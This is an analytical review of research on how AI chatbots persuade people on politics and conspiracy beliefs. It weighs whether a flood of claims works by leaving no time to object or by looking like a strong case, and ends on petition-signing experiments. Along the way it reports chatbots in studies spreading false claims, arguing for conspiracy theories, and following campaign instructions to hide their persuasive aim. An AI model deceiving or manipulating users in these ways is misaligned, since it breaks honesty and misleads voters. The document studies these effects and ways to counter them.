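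### Corrections and checks

Conspiracy beliefs that the chatbot had just created were easy to reverse. After the chatbot had argued for a theory, participants read that it might have used false information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended about 6 points below its level before either conversation. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points and ended about 3 points below its initial level.

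Belief probably fell below its starting level because the correction was itself a conversation against the theory, and such conversations lower belief by about 12 points even when nobody has been misled first. The correction also came immediately, covered the exact claims the person had heard, and included an admission of deception. These conditions are close to ideal, and a voter who talks to a campaign's chatbot can't expect any of them.

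Another approach is to help people check claims for themselves. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people put a question to what they thought was a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the assistant more credible when it wrote more conversationally.

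The website showed people either a small warning icon, a button they had to click to check the answer before continuing, a button they could click if they wished, or nothing. The icon did not lower trust. Only people who clicked a button to check the answer trusted the chatbot less. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it, but they may already have been more sceptical, so the button may account for only part of their lower trust.

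Checking one health answer is also much easier than checking a political conversation. If each claim took a minute to verify, checking the 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation would take 37 minutes.

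## Does a stream of claims work because listeners cannot answer it?

People can resist a claim by thinking of objections to it, even if they never look it up. Commentators who describe chatbots' persuasion as a Gish gallop suppose that a stream of claims changes people's minds by leaving them too little time to object. If so, the same claims would persuade people less at a slower pace.

### Scott's account of Duane Gish

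The term "Gish gallop" comes from the American anthropologist Eugenie Scott, who then led the National Center for Science Education. Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, advised scientists not to debate creationists such as Duane Gish, who could speak for 45 minutes or an hour without interruption.

Her example is the claim that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould said fossils don't support gradual evolution. A debater can make this claim in one sentence, but to answer it, a biologist has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that a famous scientist's opinion wouldn't settle the question anyway.

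If both sides have equal time, and each uses all of it, the share of claims that the second speaker can answer is:

share answered = time to make a claim / time to refute a claim

Suppose a claim takes 10 seconds to make and two minutes to refute. If each speaker has 45 minutes, the first can make 270 claims and the second can answer 22 of them, or about 8%. A longer debate doesn't raise that share, because both speakers get more time.

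Scott also writes that listeners may accept the biologist's answers about fossils and radiometric dating but still think "Yeah, but" and wonder why nobody answered the point about polonium halos, tiny marks in rock that creationists cite as evidence. However, she reports that the audiences came mostly from the creationist side, some in church buses, so some of Gish's success may have come from listeners who already agreed with him.

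A gallop doesn't have to consist of false claims, although Scott originally described it that way. In 2023 she applied the term to a mass of information that is "accurate or not", according to NCSE, the organisation she used to lead. *Gish gallop* (2024), on the etymology website Wordorigins.org, keeps the older meaning and uses "squid ink" for the same tactic with accurate and relevant facts.

A second explanation for why the tactic works appeared around 2010, when people began using the term outside debates about evolution. In 2010 the physicist Greg Gbur applied the term to a web page that listed 24 supposed counterexamples to relativity. Readers of a web page can take as much time as they like, but Gbur thought the list would work because the amount of evidence would impress people and they would not look at it closely. This is the "length implies strength" heuristic.

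The columnist Parmy Olson, writing in The Star in December 2025, used the term for chatbots in a sense closer to Scott's, in which facts and statistics come so fast that they are hard to pick apart. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* uses the similar image of a flood. The two mechanisms have different remedies, because more time should help people who can't keep up but may do nothing for people who judge a case by its length and don't want to examine it.

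### The time available in a chat

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison with human experts, the AI's replies averaged 294 words. The median conversation had six turns, and six replies of that length total 1,764 words. Marc Brysbaert's *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) estimates that adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading the AI's replies takes about 7.4 of the conversation's 14 minutes, which leaves the person about 6.6 minutes to think and type six messages.

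The AI made about 37 claims, or six per reply. After reading a reply, the person had an average of 66 seconds before the next one, or about 11 seconds per claim. Typing a 20-word answer at 40 words a minute would take 30 of the 66 seconds, leaving about six seconds per claim.

Someone talking to an elite debater has far more time for each claim, mainly because people write slowly.

| | AI | Elite debater |
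|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | just over 50 |
| Time to read a reply | 74 seconds | about 13 seconds |
| Wait for the next reply | under 1 second | about 90 seconds |
| Claims per reply | about 6 | fewer than 1 |

These figures are rough. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, so reading the AI's replies could take 6 to 10 minutes. The 14-minute figure is also the median for all the persuasive conversations, including those with slow human partners.

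Checking claims elsewhere was harder still. At a minute per claim, a person who typed nothing could check only six of the 37 claims in 6.6 minutes. The website also banned copying and pasting, so people could not paste a claim into a search engine, and the conversation ended if either side was inactive for four minutes.

But people spent only a little over two minutes on each reply, when they could have spent almost four. They don't seem to have been struggling to keep up, although people who take surveys for money have a reason to move on quickly. The calculation shows that nobody could have examined every claim, but not whether anyone tried to.

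### Experiments that blocked objections

Psychologists have tested what happens when people hear an argument but can't easily think of objections. *On Resistance to Persuasive Communications* (Festinger and Maccoby, 1964) describes an experiment in which fraternity members heard a speech attacking fraternities. Some watched the speaker, while others heard the same speech over an unrelated comic film. The group that saw the comic film generally turned further against fraternities. The film made little difference to students outside fraternities, who had less reason to object. Festinger and Maccoby concluded that the film had kept members from silently arguing back, but they didn't measure what the students were thinking.

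*Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976) found that distraction made a message more persuasive when its arguments were weak and less persuasive when they were strong. Students listened to a message about tuition fees while recording where an X flashed on a screen, and more frequent flashes made the task more distracting.

In their explanation, distraction interrupts all kinds of thoughts, including favourable ones. Suppose a strong message prompts six favourable thoughts and two objections, a balance of +4, and a weak message prompts the reverse, a balance of −4. If distraction halves every kind of thought, the balance falls to +2 for the strong message and rises to −2 for the weak one. Giving listeners less time to think should therefore help a debater with poor arguments and hurt one with good arguments.

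Fast speech resembles a Gish gallop more closely than a distraction like a flashing X does. Norman Miller and colleagues (1976), in *Speed of Speech and Persuasion*, played people in Los Angeles a recorded talk on the dangers of coffee. The talk was more persuasive at about 195 words a minute than at about 100. Listeners also found the fast speaker more credible, so speed may have persuaded them by making the speaker seem knowledgeable rather than by keeping them from forming objections.

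Smith and Shaffer (1991), in *Celerity and Cajolery*, distinguished between these explanations by using messages that students either disagreed with or already agreed with. Fast speech made the messages they disagreed with more persuasive and the others less persuasive. If speed only made speakers seem knowledgeable, it should have made both more persuasive. The results make more sense if speed interrupts people's thoughts, since those thoughts are mostly objections when people disagree and mostly supporting reasons when they agree.

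These listeners all heard speech at a pace someone else had chosen. People reading a chatbot's messages can slow down or reread, so the same pressure may not apply to them.

### What would distinguish a gallop

A chatbot that makes 37 claims could persuade someone in the ordinary way, because the person finds the claims relevant and convincing. The older experiments suggest several ways to tell this apart from a Gish gallop, which works because the listener cannot answer so many claims.

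| Test | If people can't object in time | If the claims convince them |
|---|---|---|
| Give people longer with the same messages | Persuasion falls | Persuasion stays the same or rises |
| Replace strong claims with weak ones | Weak claims persuade well if they come fast | Weak claims persuade little at any pace |
| Compare people who disagree and agree | A fast stream helps mainly with people who disagree | New facts can persuade both |
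| Encourage people to argue back | Persuasion falls sharply | Persuasion falls only if they find good objections |
| Ask again months later | The effect has mostly faded | More of the effect remains |

Some of these results would also be expected if people judged a case by its number of claims, since weak claims can impress such people and their new opinions should fade quickly. The first test best distinguishes a gallop from other explanations.

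The 2026 comparison provides evidence on two of the other tests. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with lower initial support for the policy (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those with higher support (the 75th). A gallop would produce a larger lead among opponents, but people who already agree also have less room to move up the scale. The lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The more knowledgeable people may have been quicker to object or had less to learn.

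The follow-up survey gives little support to the idea that a stream of claims works because listeners cannot answer it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to counterargue, in which case its effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%.

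This comparison can't rule out that the AI's effect faded faster than the humans'. The interval for the humans' remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so they may have kept none of their original effect or as much as a quarter of it. Both effects also faded too much to look like the lasting change that careful thought should produce.

### Arguing less with a machine

People may also object less to a chatbot because they see no point in arguing with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed their partner was an AI chatbot, and others believed it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and always argued against the person's initial view.

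People who thought they were talking to AI changed their minds more. They also expressed less disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many thought its position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion.

Tomaino tested this explanation by changing what people thought arguing could achieve. When the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, they argued with it more and its advantage over a supposed human shrank. The same happened when the researchers gave people the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when people read a message they couldn't answer.

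These experiments support the idea that counterarguing protects people's opinions, but they didn't involve a Gish gallop. The same model wrote to both groups, so the supposed AI had no obvious advantage in speed or volume. People who believed an AI was writing to them had as much chance to object as the other group, but objected less.

The protection also seems to come from a different process than the one Festinger and Maccoby proposed, in which silent objections made people reject what they heard. In Tomaino's account, people who argue back have to think of more reasons for their own position, which strengthens it. This could be another reason the AI in the expert comparison lost its lead when it had to write like a human, since people also rated it as more human.

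Other studies disagree about whether people resist persuasion less when it comes from AI. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when they thought an AI had written them. They attribute this to AI seeming better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. But *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved in a debate were more critical of the arguments. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a study in which beliefs changed regardless of whether people saw their partner as a machine or a person.

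The topic may explain some of the disagreement. Nobody can prove that morning exercise is better, so someone who wants to argue can always find another reason. But a conspiracy theory often depends on particular facts, and someone who argues back may only give the chatbot more to refute.

### Revealing the chatbot's intent

If people object less because they don't realise that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, telling them so should weaken its effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this with 1,500 UK adults in July 2026. Every participant talked to the same chatbot, which said it was contacting them for a campaign. It had instructions to use facts and hide its persuasive goal.

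One group saw no notice, a second saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the label and instructions. These figures are changes from people's first ratings, since no group had a neutral conversation for comparison.

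The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. This also means the label can't test Tomaino's idea, which requires some people to believe that their partner is human.

The instructions cut persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw the instructions reported more counterarguing, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot. They also stayed longer and wrote slightly more messages, so they didn't resist by leaving early.

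The chatbot had the same instructions and could reply just as quickly in every group, but its effect was about half as large when people knew what it was doing. This is evidence against the idea that people can't resist a stream of claims, because they resisted when they had a reason to. However, the conversations lasted at most six turns, and the result might differ with a longer or denser stream of claims.

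The trial also doesn't show that people resisted by answering the claims. They may have decided the chatbot was untrustworthy and discounted everything it told them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about counterarguing after measuring opinions, so people may have reported more objections because they hadn't changed their minds. Opponents of the policy reported far more counterarguing overall, but the effect of the disclosure didn't detectably depend on how much people had supported the policy beforehand.

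A similar warning had no clear effect in the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues. They told 132 people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief in the theory fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. After adjustment for initial belief, the warning reduced the AI's effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with an interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. Halving the standard effect would be a reduction of about 5.5 points, which is within that interval, so the experiment doesn't quite rule out a proportional reduction as large as the one in the UK trial.

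There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. A chatbot that openly contradicts someone's belief has already revealed its aim, so the warning adds little. The UK participants learned that a campaign had told its chatbot to conceal what it was doing, and the concealment may have offended them more than the attempt to persuade them.

The debate version of the conspiracy experiment is harder to reconcile with Tomaino's results. Belief fell by 11.9 points, about as much as in the standard version, even though a debate should encourage people to argue. The interval allows for the debate version being up to 3.6 points less effective, which is only a third of the standard version's effect. One explanation is that people in every version wrote out the evidence for their theory before the conversation, so they had already rehearsed their case and the chatbot could answer it directly.

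### How a chat differs from a debate

Scott found that Gish's method failed on the radio, where she could stop him after a claim and ask what else we would expect to see if it were true. A chat is more like radio than a lecture hall in this respect. The user can question any claim, ask for its source or change the subject, and the chatbot will usually respond. The user can also reread earlier messages, which stay on the screen.

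Users can also end the conversation. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study had to complete only two turns to earn a fixed fee, but their conversations averaged seven turns. People who felt bombarded would probably have stopped sooner.

In American policy debating, judges may penalise a team that fails to answer an argument, so some debaters speak extremely fast to make more arguments than their opponents can answer. A chatbot's user is both the opponent and the audience, so nobody else is there to penalise them for ignoring a claim. The brief chatbot in the conspiracy experiments also gave people fewer claims to answer, but was not detectably less persuasive.

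Another difference is that Scott's biologists knew the answers but ran out of time, while chatbot users have more control over the time but often don't know the answers. This lack of knowledge is partly why users rarely notice false claims, and extra time helps them little if they have never heard of the study the chatbot is citing.

Unanswered claims can still pile up in a chat. If each reply contains six claims and the user responds to one of them, 30 will be unanswered after six turns. Unlike Gish's opponents, the user could have stopped to answer the rest.

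### The missing experiment

None of these AI experiments varied how much time people had to object to the same claims. The restricted AI in the expert comparison replied slowly, but it also wrote shorter messages with fewer claims. The disclosure trial changed people's reasons for resisting, but not their opportunity to resist.

A direct test would use prepared messages with about six claims each, so that everyone reads the same text. Half the participants could reply immediately. The others would wait two minutes after each message, with the text still on the screen, before replying. Half of each group would read strong claims and the other half weak ones, after separate readers had checked that the claims differed in strength. Before the final opinion question, participants would list the thoughts they had while reading.

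If the stream works because listeners cannot answer it, the wait should lead people to list more objections and make the weak claims less persuasive. It should weaken the strong claims little, if at all, and might even make them more persuasive. If people instead count claims without examining them, the wait should make little difference to either kind.

The experiment would need about 2,000 people in each of the four groups, or 8,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between the wait's effect on strong claims and its effect on weak ones. This assumes that people's final opinions would vary as much as they did in the 2025 UK study.

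## Do added claims inform people, or only look like a strong case?

If lack of time to object doesn't by itself explain why a chatbot's claims persuade people, Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert persuaders offers three other possible explanations, which their data cannot separate. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include a claim that matters to a given person, or the number of claims may itself signal a strong case. If the number alone persuades people, they needn't learn anything from the claims.

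### Three models of the same effect

If each claim adds a little, the model is a straight line:

effect = b × n

Here n is the number of claims and b is the number of points each claim adds. The 2025 UK study's rate of 0.30 points per claim is an estimate of b.

Suppose instead that each person would respond to only a few particular claims and ignore the rest. A retired driver might shrug at ten figures about air quality and accept a road charge on learning that pensioners are exempt. If each claim has a probability p of mattering to a given person, the chance that they hear at least one such claim is:

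chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each claim has a 5% chance of moving a given person (p = 0.05), the chance that at least one does is 23% for 5 claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37. The average effect is this chance multiplied by the number of points that the right claim moves someone. Most claims won't move a given person, but the persuader doesn't know which ones will, so it makes sense to offer many.

The idea that the number itself impresses people has no standard formula. If people notice ratios more than differences, so that going from 5 claims to 10 impresses them about as much as going from 20 to 40, a logarithm is a reasonable choice:

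effect = c × log(1 + n)

The next table shows what each model predicts if 12 claims move opinion by 6 points. The effects are invented, but the claim counts roughly match those of the average conversation in the 2025 study, the slowed-down AI, and the unrestricted AI.

| Claims | Each claim adds a little | One claim matters | The number impresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
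| 37 | 18.5 | 11.1 | 8.5 |

If persuasion rises in a straight line with the number of claims, the 37th claim adds as much as the first. In the other two models, each added claim persuades less, either because most people have already heard the claim that matters to them or because the list already looks long. A logarithmic curve fitted the 13 conditions of the expert comparison well, which is evidence against a strictly straight line. But each claim could still add its own effect if persuaders use their strongest claims first, so the shape of the curve can't show which model is right.

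A better test would compare weak claims with strong ones, since weak claims should persuade nearly as well only if people respond to the number of claims. Grok-3's many claims produced relatively little persuasion, which hints that number alone isn't enough.

All three models predict that well-informed listeners will be persuaded less, so finding this would do little to tell the models apart. If the content of the claims persuades people, well-informed listeners move less because they have heard much of it before. If the number of claims persuades people, they move less because they can judge the claims themselves and have less need to use the number as a rough guide. An experiment would have to use good claims that are new even to well-informed people. If content matters, these claims should persuade them about as much as they persuade anyone else. If number matters, a longer list should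 still have little effect on them.

### Whether different people need different claims

If people differ greatly in which claims matter to them, a chatbot that knows someone's views in advance should pick better claims. In the 2025 study, giving the chatbot personal information increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories in which different people respond to the same message in much the same way. The small effect makes it less likely that persuasion depends on finding the one claim that matters to each person, but doesn't rule it out. That claim may depend on a detail of someone's life that neither their party nor a few sentences about their opinion would reveal.

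Conspiracy beliefs change more unevenly. In one of the experiments described earlier, a chatbot arguing against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on average, but 16% of people moved at least 40 points. Those people account for at least 6.4 points of the average, or more than half. We would expect this pattern if only some people heard a decisive fact, but also if some people are easier to persuade with any facts at all.

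### Information that moves everyone a little

The political scientist Alexander Coppock's account of persuasion fits the straight line best. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019), he argues that information moves people in the same direction and by about the same amount, whatever their politics. The effects are usually small, around 5 percentage points for something like a newspaper article or a video advertisement.

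In one of Coppock's experiments, people read a 1,000-word article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Coppock says the article lacks strong evidence, but it still moved Democrats and Republicans by similar amounts, between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale. The result was the same for about 1,000 people from an online marketplace and for a group of journalists, lawyers and other professionals with links to policymaking. Among the professionals, the two parties had started about 2.5 points apart.

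Coppock also distinguishes persuasion from liking. Someone who argues with an uncle about immigration may end up furious with him and still become slightly more worried about border security. People who say they reject evidence may only mean that they dislike it.

However, results for whole parties can't show that each member moved by the same small amount, because the two parties would also move in parallel if 23% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans heard a claim that mattered to them.

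In his dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), Coppock explains the pattern with a Bayesian model, in which people revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a person would be to hear a claim if the policy works than if it doesn't. Suppose someone thinks a policy has a 50% chance of working, then hears independent claims with a likelihood ratio of only 1.02 each. Hearing 5 claims raises the chance to 52%, 12 to 56% and 37 to 68%. Each claim adds about half a percentage point, so this kind of reasoning produces a result very close to the straight line.

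Claims in real conversations often aren't independent. If three figures come from one report and the report is wrong, all three may be wrong. A careful listener would give the second and third figures less weight, while someone who treats each as independent evidence will be persuaded more than the evidence justifies.

Coppock also uses the word "information" broadly. He counts arguments as persuasive information "regardless of their accuracy", so a made-up statistic informs people in his sense if it changes their opinion in the direction it supports. His account explains how claims could persuade people through their content, but not whether those people end up knowing more.

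### When the number of claims is evidence too

By the same formula, it can be reasonable to be impressed by a long list of arguments. Suppose a human expert can find nine good arguments for 60% of good policies but only 20% of bad ones. Hearing nine arguments then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so a person who initially thought a policy had a 50% chance of being good should raise that to 75%, even without examining the arguments.

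A chatbot can argue for almost anything. It might find 37 facts in favour of 99% of good policies and 95% of bad ones. A list that long would then be only 1.04 times as likely for a good policy as for a bad one, so its length should move someone who is 50% sure a policy is good to only 51%. People who have learned from human speakers that longer lists usually mean better cases would therefore trust a chatbot's list far too much.

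True facts can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that 40 equally strong facts bear on a policy, 20 on each side, and a chatbot mentions ten in favour. A neutral source choosing ten at random would pick only favourable ones about once in 4,600 tries. A listener who thinks the chatbot is neutral will therefore wrongly conclude that the evidence is heavily one-sided. A listener who knows it is arguing for the policy should conclude only that at least ten favourable facts exist.

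This may partly explain why a campaign's chatbot lost half its effect when people could read its instructions and learned that someone had selected the facts for them. But they might have resisted just as much because they felt deceived, without thinking about selection.

Other superficial signs of a strong case don't seem to explain AI's success. In the expert comparison, AI used fewer words of strong conviction, such as "absolutely", and fewer hedges than human persuaders did. When Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for these differences, AI's lead did not shrink.

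### Feeling informed

Much of the evidence that chatbots inform people comes from asking people whether they learned anything. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Chatbots argued for one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of conversation, making 15 conditions, and the second compared eight prompts.

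Conditions in which people felt they had learned more also raised support for the petition more. The correlation was 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second, close to the 0.90 across prompts in the 2025 study.

Across the same conditions, how much people felt they had learned had no clear relationship with the share who signed the petition (correlations of −0.15 and −0.16). This counts against the worry that people rate a conversation as informative just because it changed their minds. If they did, we might expect higher ratings in the conditions where more people signed. The correlations are imprecise, though, because they are based on only 15 and 8 conditions.

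A charity experiment in the expert comparison gives a reason to distrust people's ratings of what they experienced. The chatbot was instructed to share facts about what individual donations achieve, yet people rated it above professional canvassers on all 14 questions, including those about emotion, regret and commitment. Its lead was largest on making specific plans to act (15.0 points), compared with 10.3 points on providing facts. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

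The ratings also don't show whether people were informed or only impressed. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's pace and length, its ratings for teaching people something and for having strong arguments fell by the same amount, which we would expect in either case.

Attitudes to AI may also affect these self-reports. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters learn about the political landscape before choosing a party. Most people agreed that they had gained understanding. But the odds of reporting a larger gain were 2.4 times as high among people who used chatbots daily as among those who rarely or never did, and people who liked AI also reported larger gains. Regular users may be better at getting useful answers, or may just give more generous ratings. Inaccurate claims leave people feeling as well informed as accurate ones do, so a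 high rating can't show that someone has learned anything true.

### What persuaded people say

In Costello and colleagues' first experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the 584 people whose belief had fallen described in their own words what they found persuasive about the chatbot's comments, and the 474 others explained why they were not persuaded by them. GPT-4o then checked each answer for 15 themes. This analysis left out everyone who had talked to the chatbot that avoided facts.

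People who were persuaded mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that answered their own claims. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People who were not persuaded often complained of too little evidence or depth, and some thought the AI was biased. Among the persuaded, 22% of those whose belief had fallen by 20 points or less also made a criticism, compared with 6% of those whose belief had fallen more.

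These answers suggest that the content of the claims matters, but people are not always good at identifying what changed their minds. "It gave me facts" is a more respectable reason to give a researcher than "there seemed to be a lot of it". Someone impressed by a long list of statistics might also sincerely describe the experience as learning facts.

### Measuring knowledge

A better test is to measure what people believe before and after. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials that did this with 2,858 UK residents. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again.

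In the first trial, people used either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones on the topics they had researched. Research widened the gap in agreement between true and false statements by 0.26 units, compared with an average gap of 0.67 units. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 units (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). People with a chatbot finished in about 18 minutes, and people with a search engine took about 20.

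Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two nationally representative American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, but not substantially more than people who used Google.

In the second UK trial, which is more relevant to persuasion, one version of GPT-4o was told to support a randomly chosen side of the issue, and another was told to agree with whatever the user already believed. Neither version detectably changed how much people learned compared with ordinary GPT-4o. So telling a chatbot to persuade doesn't necessarily leave its users worse informed.

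But it doesn't show that a successful persuader informs people, because the persuasive instructions didn't detectably change people's political views either, compared with the ordinary chatbot. Participants came with a research task, so they may have treated the chatbot more like a reference book than an opponent. The researchers also didn't report how many claims the chatbot made.

Choosing sides at random could also hide a problem. Suppose a chatbot arguing for higher immigration makes people believe falsehoods that favor its side and doubt falsehoods that favor the other, and a chatbot arguing against it does the reverse. Both would distort people's picture of the issue, but these effects could cancel out in the average across all false statements.

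A test of whether persuasive conversations inform people would include facts that weaken the chatbot's case. If a chatbot argues for a road charge, people should answer questions about the charge's drawbacks as well as its benefits. If the conversation informed them, they should do better on both, or at least no worse on the drawbacks. People who heard only one side may do better on the benefits but become less accurate about the policy as a whole.

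### Who changes their mind

The political scientist David Broockman told The Ringer that people are easier to persuade on topics they know less about. He argued that after ten years of news about Donald Trump, one more description of him is unlikely to change anyone's opinion.

In the expert comparison, AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. This fits both accounts, because such people have less to learn and should also be less impressed by a long list.

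In the petition experiments, chatbots changed the opinions of non-supporters much more than those of people who already supported the petition. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a lack of room at the top of the scale didn't explain the difference. This result is hard to reconcile with Coppock's claim that everyone moves by about the same amount, unless supporters already knew most of the facts in favour. In that case, both groups could respond equally to new information, but supporters would have received less of it.

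Costello and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among people with conspiracy beliefs and didn't find it. People who said they had already heard many counterarguments, or had discussed the theory with people who disagreed, changed their minds about as much as others. This seems odd if the chatbot works by telling people things they don't know. But these people may not have heard the counterarguments the chatbot used, and nobody measured whether its facts were new to them.

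People who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak changed their beliefs less, by 3.5 points for each standard deviation on that question. They may have heard only poor arguments, or they may find most arguments against their theory poor.

Measuring people's open-mindedness might distinguish the two accounts. People who want their beliefs to fit the evidence should respond to good claims and have less reason to rely on a list's length. Costello and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment on 623 people who had completed a questionnaire about 12 days after talking to a chatbot. It included questions such as whether their beliefs matter more than evidence against them. The chatbot's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in open-mindedness (0.5 to 7.0).

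People answered the questionnaire afterwards, so those who had changed their minds may have described themselves as more open-minded because of it. This probably explains little, since people who had argued with a chatbot scored no higher than the control group. A bigger problem is the weak evidence that open-mindedness mattered. By the Bayes factor, one of the study's own measures, the data were almost as likely if it made no difference. People willing to revise their beliefs may also be easier to persuade by any method, good or bad.

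Trust in AI was more clearly related to persuasion. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a 2.1-point larger effect. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group did, so deference to AI can't explain most of the effect.

### What is left months later

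If a long list only looks like a strong case, its effect should fade quickly once the list is out of sight.

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. This compares well with ordinary political messages, which Coppock reports keep one-third to one-half of their effect after only ten days.

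The expert comparison followed people for longer, and about 14% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, about 1% would have remained after five months and almost nothing after ten. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the change fades early and a small part lasts.

That pattern could arise if people got only a brief impression of a strong case from most of the claims and learned something lasting from a few. But it could equally arise because people forget new facts quickly at first and then more slowly. Opinions that depend on remembering those facts might fade in the same way, even if the claims had informed people well.

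AI's lead over humans is more revealing than its total effect, because the extra claims are supposed to explain the lead. The lead was 5.6 points immediately after the conversations and 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) at the follow-up, so about 27% of it remained (9% to 43%). If the extra claims had made only a passing impression, the lead should have faded faster than the rest of AI's effect, and there is no sign that it did. However, the range of uncertainty is wide, and the researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

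A lasting change in opinion is modest evidence that extra claims do more than look impressive. It can't show whether many claims each added a little or only one mattered, because either could have a lasting effect. It also can't show that people remembered anything accurate, since an uncorrected false claim can last as long as a true one.

By contrast, Costello and colleagues report that the effect on conspiracy beliefs in their earlier experiments had not weakened substantially after two months. A belief that rests on one or two supposed facts may stay changed once a person learns they are false, whereas people keep hearing new facts and arguments about taxes or immigration in the news. Some of the fading in the political studies may therefore be due to what people heard afterwards rather than how the chatbot persuaded them.

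## Where does adding claims stop helping?

Campaigns usually want people to act, for example by voting, donating or signing a petition. Prompts that fill a conversation with facts are good at changing opinions, but they seem to have no such advantage in getting people to act. They also can't influence people who never start the conversation.

### Signing a petition

In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured both opinions and actions. In September 2025 and March 2026, most of the 14,779 participants talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that was trying to get them to sign one of eight real petitions. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they went to a separate web page, entered their name and email address, and accepted emails from the organization behind the petition.

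Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points over a neutral conversation in the first experiment, and by 19.7 points in the second, which compared eight prompts.

| Prompt | What the chatbot was to do | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven strategies | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
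| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to firmer and firmer promises | 20.6 |
| Four others | Stir emotion, appeal to the person's self-image, evoke future regret, or explain what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information | Give new facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

The information prompt was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. Similarly, in the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a list of 200. But the two raised signing by almost the same amount (12 and 13 points, respectively).

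Across conditions, the effect on opinion had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). These correlations are very imprecise because the experiments had only 15 and 8 conditions. The standard formula gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. Each prompt also had only about 1,000 participants, so a 4-point gap between two prompts could be due to chance. The 7.5-point gap between the combined prompt and the information prompt is harder to attribute to chance.

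The prompt built around facts about the issue produced no more signatures than other prompts, and probably fewer. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, so Hackenburg and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that information changes opinions but not behaviour. However, every persuasive chatbot also pressed people to sign, which the neutral one didn't, and this pressure may account for much of the effect under all eight prompts.

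### Changing minds and mobilizing supporters

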